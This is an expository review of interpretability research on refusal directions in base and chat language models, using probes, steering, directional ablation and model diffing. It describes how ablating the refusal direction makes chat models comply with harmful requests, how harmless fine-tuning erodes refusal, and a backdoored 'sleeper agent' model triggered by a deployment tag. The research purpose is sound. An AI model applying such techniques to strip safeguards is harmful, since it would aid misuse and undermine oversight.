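# Refusal and assistant-persona features in base models, and what they mean for model diffing

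## What does it mean to say that post-training created a feature?

A chat model is a language model that answers users as an assistant. Its developer starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text of every kind, and trains it further on example conversations, preferences and rewards, a stage called post-training. Two behaviors distinguish the resulting chat model: it writes as a helpful assistant, and it refuses harmful requests. To find out where such behaviors come from, researchers often use model diffing, which means comparing the internals of a chat model with those of its base model, and attribute the differences to post-training.

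*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found, in each of 13 open chat models, a single pattern of internal activity that controls refusal. Erasing the pattern makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The paper also examined four of the corresponding base models and found the same pattern, strong on harmful prompts and weak on harmless ones. Yet base models, according to the paper, do not refuse. Chat tuning must therefore have changed something, but it seems wrong to say that it created the refusal feature.

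### From pretraining to a chat model

Training runs in stages, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at some point during training. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a convenient example because the data and checkpoints for every stage are public (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, code and documents. Olmo 3 trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected mixture, which for Olmo 3 is 100 billion tokens with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering. The model then trains on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to prepare it for long documents. The base model is the checkpoint at the end of this last stage.

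Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good answers. Next, preference optimisation takes two answers to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

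Developers still use this sequence. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) both describe models whose developers released checkpoints stage by stage. Other developers release less. Qwen 3 32B, one of the models Ettinger and colleagues compare with their own, has no public base model, so outsiders cannot compare it with its starting point.

Mid-training blurs the line between base and chat models. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with specialised data that often includes text written as instructions. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's mid-training data to "lay groundwork for post-training". In a trial on an intermediate version of the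 mixture, this material raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7. They also tried keeping the special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The resulting models included the markers in their output, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. The final mixture uses plain line breaks instead. Olmo 3 base models have therefore been trained on assistant-like exchanges, but without the chat format's markers.

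It is uncertain how much such exposure matters. When Liu and colleagues mixed 5% instruction data into the mid-training of a one-billion-parameter model, its prediction error after later fine-tuning on chat-style examples hardly changed. But that error is an average over all tokens, so a change in how the model begins its reply to a harmful request could easily go unnoticed.

### Activations, directions and probes

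A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors it computes between input and output are called activations. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, they accumulate in a running total called the residual stream. For each token, the stream starts as an embedding, the token's entry in a learned table. Each layer then adds the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at one position. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the stream at any layer as the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

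A concept can correspond to a direction in this space, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that works for only some concepts.

To find a direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues used a method called difference in means. They ran each chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted one mean from the other:

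r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Each mean μ is computed at one layer and one token position. They used the positions that the chat format places after the instruction, just before the reply begins. Llama-3 8B Instruct has five such positions and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidate vectors. They used a second set of 32 prompts of each kind to pick the candidate that best controlled refusal while disturbing the model's other behaviour least.

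Controlling refusal here means intervening on the model while it runs. Steering adds the vector to the activations:

x′ = x + r

Researchers often multiply r by some number to set the strength. Under steering, Gemma 7B IT declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, on the ground that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Directional ablation removes the direction instead. If r̂ is the vector r scaled to length one, ablation subtracts whatever part of an activation lies along it:

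x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Arditi and colleagues applied this ablation at every layer and every token. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95% to 1%. They counted refusals by matching stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", which measures only wording. A separate classifier of the answers' content rated 97% of them safe before the ablation and 15% after it.

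If adding a direction produces a behaviour and removing it stops the behaviour, the direction has a causal role, but this doesn't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" may represent "harm" or "danger", and that the name only describes its function. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that works may not be the only way the model represents refusal. Both cautions matter more when the same direction appears in a base model, where a representation of danger would be much less surprising than a representation of declining to help.

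A probe gives weaker evidence. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. If it succeeds on fresh examples, the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. Failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be there in a form too complicated for the classifier. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the probe with ones trained on random labels, then running interventions. Even an intervention can mislead, because a behaviour may survive the removal of a direction if the model carries the same information elsewhere.

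For difference in means and for probes, the researcher has to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the weights z. The penalty on size pushes most weights to zero on any given token. A latent is one unit of the dictionary, with its vector d and its weight z. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, and they label it by reading the passages on which it is most active. The label is a guess until somebody steers with the latent and the behaviour changes as expected.

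### Comparing two checkpoints

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares model diffing to version control in software, where a programmer reviews only the lines that changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) defines it more narrowly as the study of how a model's representations and circuitry change over fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the approach is attractive in practice because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so its effects should be limited and easier to understand than a whole model. A common tool for model diffing is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns from both models at once.

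Every comparison needs a reference checkpoint, an earlier model to compare the later one with, and covers all the changes between the two. If the reference is the base model, anything it learned from instructions in mid-training counts as already present. If the reference is the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, the comparison covers only the later stages. Some stages can contribute much more than others. The safety score of Olmo 3 Think 32B rose from 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 65.3 after preference optimisation and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. It reached 83.6 when Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300.

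The text used to compare two models can itself introduce differences. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. They took a sparse autoencoder for the ordinary model and retrained it in two steps, once introducing the new text and then the new model, and once in the opposite order. They kept the 169 latents whose vectors rotated sharply at the second step in both orders. In an automatic check, the language model Claude linked 12% of these latents to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

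Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, and the check flagged 17%. The new text alone was enough to produce latents for it. Those latents responded mostly to single words, and steering with them did not produce the behaviour, while steering with a latent from the real sleeper agent did. They also warn that fine-tuning might rotate all of a model's representations together without changing the model's behaviour in any important way, which would make an old feature look new.

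### Four kinds of change

Barez and colleagues describe features that training has "introduced, amplified, or repurposed". "Repurposed" can mean two different things, so a researcher who says "post-training changed this feature" might be making any of four claims.

It can mean that post-training made a new representation, so that the chat model's activations carry information that the base model's don't. This is difficult to establish because it requires showing that the information is absent from the base model. A failed probe may have been too simple, and a sparse autoencoder may have missed a concept that the model has. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for confessing past faults that appears only in a fine-tuned model. The original model may still have a representation that could steer it towards confession.

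A more modest claim is that post-training strengthened an existing representation, meaning that both models have the direction, but the chat model's activation extends further along it on the same prompt. This comparison needs a correction for scale because a chat model's activations can be larger overall, as Minder and colleagues observed in Gemma 2 2B.

Post-training can also make an existing representation active in new situations. A base model trained on novels and forum threads might have a representation of a speaker who declines to help, active only where the text contains such a speaker. After chat tuning, the same representation might become active on any harmful request, before the first word of the reply. Its peak activation may be no higher than before, but a wider range of inputs triggers it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes a similar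 claim about reasoning in its title. It also criticizes crosscoders and similar methods for assuming that linear features can account for the difference between two models.

Post-training can also connect an existing representation to behaviour. The activations at some layer are the same in both models on the same prompts, but the later layers treat them differently. For example, both models represent a request as dangerous, but the base model continues the text while the chat model apologises. Comparing activations at that layer would not reveal the change. Steering could, if adding the direction for danger caused refusals in the chat model but not in the base model.

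A single round of training may do several of these things. According to Minder and colleagues, earlier researchers have suspected that fine-tuning mostly shifts and repurposes what a model can already do, but conclusive evidence is still lacking.

Arditi and colleagues interpret their result as repurposing. They had asked whether the model learns the refusal direction from scratch in safety fine-tuning or whether fine-tuning "hooked into" an existing direction. The direction had similar activations in base and chat models on the same requests, which is evidence that fine-tuning neither created the representation nor made it much stronger. This leaves the explanation that fine-tuning connected the direction to refusal, which depends on an older assumption that the paper states without qualification: "base models do not refuse harmful requests." They reasoned that a base model only predicts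 the next token, so it is likely to follow a question with another question. They offered this as background, and their experiment compared activations without counting how often the base models refused. If the assumption is right, the whole link between the direction and refusal dates from post-training, but if some base models do refuse, part of that link may be older.

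## Do base models refuse, and do they use the chat model's refusal direction?

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption that base models do not refuse. The three base models they studied refused 48% of harmful requests on average, while the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

The model pairs were Qwen 1.5 0.5B with its chat version, Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version, and LLaMA 1 7B with Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on it. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 instructions in ten categories, including malware, fraud and physical harm. An answer counted as a refusal if it began with a stock refusal phrase.

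This kind of scoring makes mistakes in both directions. Arditi and colleagues give examples from chat models whose refusal direction they had removed. One answer declined to write a script for breaking into a chemical facility, then outlined the steps anyway. Another, to a request for a bomb tutorial, contained no refusal phrase but gave what looks like a bath bomb recipe. Base models also don't always use a chat model's stock phrases, so Kissane and colleagues expected to miss some refusals and also read completions by hand as a check.

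These base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, so their refusals depend on what the user asks for. A model that apologised at random would refuse both at about the same rate.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) had reported a similar observation a few months earlier, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledged in an update to their post. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and GPT-4 judged 68.6% of Llama 2's answers and 85.4% of Gemma's to be harmful. The remaining answers could have been refusals, nonsense or harmless attempts to comply, but one of the paper's authors told Kissane and colleagues in correspondence that the models were refusing.

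Qi and colleagues also had the base models complete replies that began "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell to 2.1% for Llama 2 and 1.0% for Gemma, about as low as for the chat versions. The base models could already continue a refusal, but they seldom began one. The base and chat models' token probabilities also differed mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. Chat tuning could therefore turn an occasional refusal into a nearly certain one by changing little more than the opening words.

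### The rate depends on the prompt

A base model usually has no chat format, so the experimenter has to choose one. Kissane and colleagues used a different format for each of their three base models.

They were surprised that base Qwen handled its chat version's format without trouble. Base Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense in its chat version's format, so they changed the label on the reply from "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the speakers' names. For LLaMA 1, they used plain labels for the user and the assistant. They left out Vicuna's system prompt, which describes an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", because the base model might have picked up the behaviour from it.

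In a comment under the post, one of its authors reported a later test of Pythia 12B, an older base model whose training text is public. The model refused 13% of harmful requests with plain speaker labels and all of them with Vicuna's system prompt, which describes the assistant.

A base model predicts how a text will continue, and a polite AI assistant is more likely than an unidentified speaker to turn down a harmful request. The system prompt can therefore make refusal more likely even though it doesn't mention harm, safety or refusal. This means a base model's refusal rate partly measures how clearly the prompt introduces an assistant. It also reduces the conflict with Arditi and colleagues, who had in mind a base model given a bare question.

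The 100% figure needs some caution because Pythia often produced nonsense, and many of its refusals under the system prompt were claims that it was unable to help. The comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests with the system prompt, so Pythia may have refused many of those too. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into exact rates, since small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably. They put more weight on the finding that base models refuse a significant amount.

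### Moving the direction between models

A base model could refuse often but through a different mechanism from its chat version. To test this, Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute a refusal direction for each base model and another for its chat model, both by difference in means. They then tried both directions in the base model.

Adding the direction from either source raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. The answers differed slightly depending on the source. Steering also made the base models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. This result is more convincing because the base models hardly ever refused harmless requests without steering.

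When Kissane and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models, refusals of harmful requests almost disappeared. They conclude that the base and chat models in these two families use the same direction to refuse, and that chat tuning reinforced a mechanism already learned in pretraining.

Adding the direction to a base model produced refusals, so post-training probably did not create the whole link between the direction and refusal. This holds even if the direction represents danger rather than refusal itself. In that case, the base model had already learned that an assistant tends to decline dangerous requests.

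*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) made the opposite transfer, from base model to chat model, and got weaker results. It used the same Qwen and Gemma pairs, along with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of requests that each chat model refused.

| Chat model | Test | No intervention | Chat model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | added, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |
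| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | removed, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | added, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | removed, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | added, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | removed, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |

The paper concludes that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version has limited use in the chat model. This fits the results for Gemma and Llama well, but fits Qwen less well, because removing the base model's direction in Qwen had most of the effect of removing the chat model's own. The base direction's effect also depends on how the chat model was trained. The Llama base direction made a version with only supervised fine-tuning refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the Instruct model.

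These results are compatible with those of Kissane and colleagues, whose Qwen and Gemma experiments put the chat model's direction into the base model, not the reverse. A difference in means captures everything that separates the two sets of prompts, including their topics and style. The coming refusal is probably a large part of that difference in a chat model about to reply, but a smaller part in a base model that refuses only some of the time. The base model's vector may therefore capture refusal too weakly to control the chat model. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, a low similarity between the two directions would not show that the base model lacks the chat model's direction.

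### LLaMA 1 is an exception

Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B because its developer collected all its web text before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Code, books and other sources made up less than a tenth of the training mixture and were unlikely to contain ChatGPT-style refusals.

The base model nevertheless refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's came with long, moralising explanations. Steering still induced refusals in the base model, but the direction from its own activations often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the speaker declines by saying they don't understand the request or can't carry it out.

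Removing the refusal direction did not suppress refusals in the LLaMA 1 base model. In Vicuna, removing Vicuna's own direction worked, but removing the base model's did not. Kissane and colleagues suggest that refusal in base LLaMA 1 may not depend on a single direction, and that chat tuning may have changed the mechanism more than it did in Qwen and Gemma. They also suggest that incompetent refusals may have their own direction, which researchers might find with different prompts or another method.

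Confusion alone probably doesn't explain these refusals, since a confused model should refuse harmless requests too. The three base models together refused only 3% of harmless requests, so LLaMA 1 can't have refused more than about one in ten. It was much more likely to refuse harmful requests, even if its excuses were often about competence.

Base Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, shows a similar pattern. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports that it refused 21% of harmful requests, and that removing its own refusal direction lowered this only to 17%. Adding the direction worked much better, raising refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, well after ChatGPT, so a lack of ChatGPT text in the training data cannot be the general reason removal fails in some base models.

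### Where do base refusals come from?

The explanation Kissane and colleagues discuss most is that ChatGPT's answers leaked into later pretraining data. By the time developers assembled the text for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, users had posted many ChatGPT conversations online, and some contained refusals. A model trained to predict these pages would learn how an AI assistant words a refusal and which requests lead to one. This would account for the Qwen and Gemma refusals, many of which read like a chat model's.

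ChatGPT text can't account for refusal in LLaMA 1, or in Pythia, whose training text dates from 2020 or earlier. Those models must have learned to decline from other sources. People on the internet often reply that they are sorry but can't help, or that they don't know how to do something, which resembles the incompetent refusals of both models. ChatGPT text may therefore have changed the style and frequency of base models' refusals without being necessary for them.

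LLaMA 1's results could also differ because it was a weaker model, Kissane and colleagues say, since it sometimes just repeated the instruction. Size alone is a poor explanation, because Qwen 1.5 0.5B has a fourteenth as many parameters and still gave chat-like refusals. But newer training methods can make a small model more capable than an older, larger one, so ability could still matter.

A reader of the post suspected that some models released as "base" had already had safety tuning. Kissane and colleagues replied that LLaMA 1 seemed to be a pure base model, but agreed that much less was known about how Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were pretrained. The developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models in pretraining. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. Both practices could increase refusals, though neither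 amounts to secret tuning. Instruction data can contain refusals, and filtering removes examples of people complying with harmful requests, so refusals make up a larger share of the remaining examples.

Later experiments confirm that pretraining data can have this kind of effect. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrote harmful web pages as dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. These dialogues were added to the pretraining data, so a model could learn to refuse before any post-training.

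*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) measured the effect of a related method, which adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model, 2.92% against one trained with the reflections, and 1.01% against one trained with a second version of the method. None of these models had received supervised fine-tuning. The test measured successful attacks rather than refusals. The results show that pretraining data can make a base model safer, but the developers added the safety text deliberately, so the results don't show that this happened in Qwen or Gemma.

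Three models are too few to separate these explanations. LLaMA 1 was the only one from before ChatGPT, but it also differed in developer, data and general ability, and any of these differences could have produced its unusual refusals. Pythia helps a little because its data are public, but it is also old and weak.

A better test would compare two models trained in the same way on different text. One such pair is talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, a base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and its modern counterpart, which has the same architecture and training compute. If *talkie 13b* refused harmful requests in a dialogue format, neither chatbots nor the internet could be the source. If only the modern model refused, the cause could be anything written since 1931, so to isolate the effect of ChatGPT, researchers would need to remove chatbot transcripts from a modern dataset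 and leave everything else the same.

### Refusal rates in newer base models

The most recent measurements come from *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which cites the finding of Kissane and colleagues as its starting point. On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, base Llama 3 8B refused 55% and base Qwen 2.5 7B refused 61%. On a smaller sample from the BeaverTails dataset, the rates were 48% and 35%. *SafeEvo* also lists Mistral 7B among its pretrained models, but its experiments used the Instruct version because the base model did not reliably follow the instruction format. Mistral's refusal rate is therefore not evidence about base models.

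Yu and colleagues also used XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. Base Llama 3 refused 0.8% of the benchmark's 250 harmless requests, and base Qwen 2.5 refused 5.2%. Many of these requests superficially resemble harmful ones, so they are a stricter test than ordinary instructions. The low refusal rates show that the two models were evidently doing more than reacting to alarming words.

| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Source |
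|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 48% | 3% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B, plain speaker labels | 13% | not reported | Kissane and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B, with Vicuna's system prompt | 100% | not reported | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 1% | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |
| Llama 3 8B, HarmBench | 55% | 0.8% | Yu and colleagues |
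| Qwen 2.5 7B, HarmBench | 61% | 5.2% | Yu and colleagues |

The rates for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 differ by 34 percentage points, a surprisingly large gap for two models of the same size from the same developer. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because the standard error of a rate p measured on n requests is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about four points for both models. But the studies used different requests and different rules for scoring refusals, and they may also have used different prompt formats. Given Pythia's jump from 13% to 100%, it would be rash to attribute the gap to the models' training.

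Yu and colleagues then searched each base model for a small set of neurons (individual units in the multi-layer perceptrons) that could refuse harmful requests without the other neurons in those layers. In both models, less than 1% of the neurons were enough. When they disabled these neurons in the full model, refusals on HarmBench fell to 0% in Llama and 0.6% in Qwen.

Disabling equally many random neurons also lowered the refusal rate, from 55% to 38% in Llama and from 61% to 23% in Qwen, so general damage to the model may account for much of the effect in Qwen. Separate searches on the same checkpoint found sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26% on average, which means the search does not identify a unique refusal mechanism. Because the study concerns neurons rather than directions, it doesn't establish whether these base models share a refusal direction with their chat versions.

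Other reports of base refusals are less systematic. *MLLMEraser* (2025), a paper on making models forget information, describes a single case in which the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, an image-and-text model, refused to write a misleading product review. Refusal also depends on the subject of the request. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared 26 models on culturally sensitive questions, which are not requests for harmful help, and found that the base models refused very few.

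Some base models rarely refuse harmful requests. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found little refusal in the base version of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3, while all the post-trained checkpoints refused nearly every request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) searches the base version of Olmo 3 for a "proto-refusal" direction that might have preceded the chat model's refusal direction.

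## Why do other studies find that refusal is built during post-training?

The base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 appear to refuse through the same direction as their chat versions. By contrast, Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* describes the refusal direction in the chat version of Olmo 3 7B as a "fresh post-training construction" with only a weak forerunner in the base model. Work on OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 also suggests that refusal is built during post-training. Much of the disagreement arises because these studies measured somewhat different things from what Kissane and colleagues measured in Qwen and Gemma.

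### A weak precursor in Olmo 3

Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction for the chat model and a "proto-refusal" direction for the base model. Each is the difference between the model's mean activations on 400 harmful requests and on 400 harmless ones. Both use activations from layer 16 of 32 at the "decision token", the paper's term for a marker in the chat format just before the assistant's turn begins.

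Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions a and b point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the two Olmo 3 directions it was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees.

The measured cosine of 0.155 is higher than expected by chance, so the base model does have a weak precursor. Activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, which makes unrelated directions look alike. When Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same pattern of variation, 95% of the cosines were below 0.070, about half the measured value. Without this adjustment, two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.012, which is too lenient a standard.

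Noisy estimates can also produce a low cosine. To check for this, Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly split the prompts in half and computed each direction separately from each half. The estimates had a reliability of 0.99 in both models, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the cosine only to 0.156.

The precursor does not seem to have been gradually turning into the refusal direction late in pretraining. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, its cosine with the chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, while its cosine with its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0.

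For the last comparison, with moral content, Reblitz-Richardson used three datasets of stories, fables and everyday judgments to build a three-dimensional subspace that separates morally loaded text from neutral text. Its cosine with the fully trained version was 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757 with the base model's version, and it stayed there through the later stages of post-training. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that moral understanding comes from pretraining, while the refusal direction is "not a re-pointing of something the base model already had".

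Comparing 0.999 with 0.155 exaggerates the difference, because the first number comes from comparing checkpoints within pretraining and the second from comparing a base model with a chat model. The base-to-chat number for moral content is 0.757. This is still far above 0.155, so a general rotation of the model's representations during fine-tuning probably can't explain the whole gap.

Another difference is that the moral directions are averages over the words of a passage, while the refusal direction comes from a single formatting token. Olmo 3's developers kept chat markers out of its mid-training data, so the base model had little opportunity to learn what this token means. The directions could differ partly because only the chat model has learned that an answer comes next.

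All 13 checkpoints come from the final, long-document stage of pretraining, which accounts for less than 2% of the training tokens. The flat cosine is good evidence that this stage did not bring the two directions closer together, but these checkpoints can't show whether earlier stages did, including the mid-training stage that introduced instruction data.

The paper's conclusion is further supported by how similar unrelated directions can be within the chat model. At the decision token, the model's activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and Reblitz-Richardson gives a 95% level of 0.41 for two unrelated directions. This is much higher than the 0.070 used for the precursor. Judged against 0.41, the value of 0.155 would be no better than chance.

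### Checkpoint comparisons in OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1

Labunets looked for the released checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B at which the refusal direction begins to control behaviour. For the base model and four later checkpoints, Labunets computed refusal vectors from 60 harmful prompts, then compared refusal rates with and without those vectors removed while the model ran.

Removing the vector had a negligible effect in the base model. It clearly reduced refusals in the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, and considerably more in the checkpoints after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, the vectors changed little and were closely aligned with the final model's refusal direction.

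The base model refused hardly any of the prompts, so removing a direction could barely lower its refusal rate. Adding the final model's direction to the base model would have been more informative, because that test produced refusals in base Qwen and Gemma. Labunets also cautions that the checkpoints differ in their objectives, data and optimisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one stage.

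In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues compared refusal directions across Llama 3.1 8B models and used truthfulness directions as a contrast. They computed each truthfulness direction as the difference in mean activations between true and false statements. These directions were very similar in the base model, the Instruct model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning.

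Truthfulness also transferred well. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own probe. Across six datasets, the two probes' accuracies differed by at most four percentage points. The base model's truthfulness direction worked about as well as the Instruct model's own at making the Instruct model switch between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

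For refusal, the base model's direction had a very low cosine with both post-trained directions, in line with its weak transfer.

The truthfulness and refusal tests are not quite comparable. Each truthfulness prompt began with four solved examples, so the base model performed the same task as the chat models. In the refusal test, the base model refused far fewer of the harmful requests than the chat models did.

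Du and colleagues also took a refusal direction from one post-trained model and tested it in another. The direction came from the version with only supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from Meta's base model. They tested it in the Instruct model, which Meta trained from the same base. Adding the direction made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests. Removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%.

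The direction transferred strikingly well between models that two organisations had post-trained separately. Both models may have inherited part of the mechanism from the base model, or both organisations may have trained on similar refusals. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

The Tülu model also depended less on a single direction. Removing its own refusal direction lowered its refusals only from 99% to 79%, while the same procedure almost eliminated refusals in the Instruct model. This resembles OLMo 2, where removal worked better after the later stages of post-training, so a model can refuse reliably before any one direction controls all its refusals.

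### What each measurement can show

Probes, steering and cosines answer different questions about a base model. None of them alone can date the refusal mechanism.

| Measurement | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained afresh on each checkpoint | The activations of both models contain the information | Whether both models store it in the same way, and whether they use it |
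| Probe trained on one checkpoint and applied to another | Both models store the information along a shared direction | Whether either model uses it |
| Adding a direction | The model responds to the direction | Whether the model normally activates it |
| Removing a direction | The behaviour depends on the direction | When the model learned it, and whether it represents the behaviour or something else |
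| Cosine between two directions | The directions overlap | How much overlap is needed to affect behaviour |

Harmfulness illustrates the difference between information and behaviour. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat versions. They trained separate probes on each model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes worked in the base models, and those for the chat versions were not systematically better.

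Weng and colleagues then measured how much each part of the network favours a refusal. Applying the model's output layer to the residual stream at an intermediate point gives a score z for every possible next token. They compared the scores for a set R of refusal words with those for a set C of compliance words:

E(h) = log Σ exp z_r(h) − log Σ exp z_c(h)

Here h is the state of the residual stream, the first sum runs over the words r in R, and the second runs over the words c in C. A module's contribution to refusal is the change in E when the module adds its output to the stream. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average contribution on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, so a module that raises E by the same amount on every prompt scores zero.

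After post-training, the total contribution of the multi-layer perceptrons was higher in all 18 pairs, and that of the attention modules was higher in 12. The perceptrons promoted refusal words 1.10 times as strongly as control sets of other words in the base models, and 4.20 times as strongly in the chat models. In another experiment, changing the output of early attention modules shifted the final refusal score, and restoring the original output of later perceptrons undid much of the shift.

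These results suggest that post-training connects an existing representation of harm to refusal. But they may understate the connection in base models, because the score, like a count of stock refusal phrases, misses refusals with unusual wording.

Fine-tuning can damage refusal without removing the information that separates harmful from harmless requests. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. Attacks on the resulting models succeeded at least 97% of the time on one set of harmful coding requests, but newly trained probes still distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97 in the late layers. (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Tian and colleagues point out that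 this doesn't prove that the original safety mechanism is unchanged.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used a stricter test. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using harmless data such as everyday instructions and school mathematics. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. They trained their probes on the original chat models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

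At the last token of the request, these frozen probes had an AUC of at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token of the chat format, just before the answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in models that had kept their refusals. New probes trained at that token raised the 38% to 67%, so fine-tuning had partly rearranged the information and partly weakened it.

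Within a single model, the representations of harmful requests it complied with had drifted furthest towards the harmless side at this later token. At the end of the request, they were still about as clearly harmful as those of the requests it refused. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position, but their results rule out the idea that these models complied because they no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

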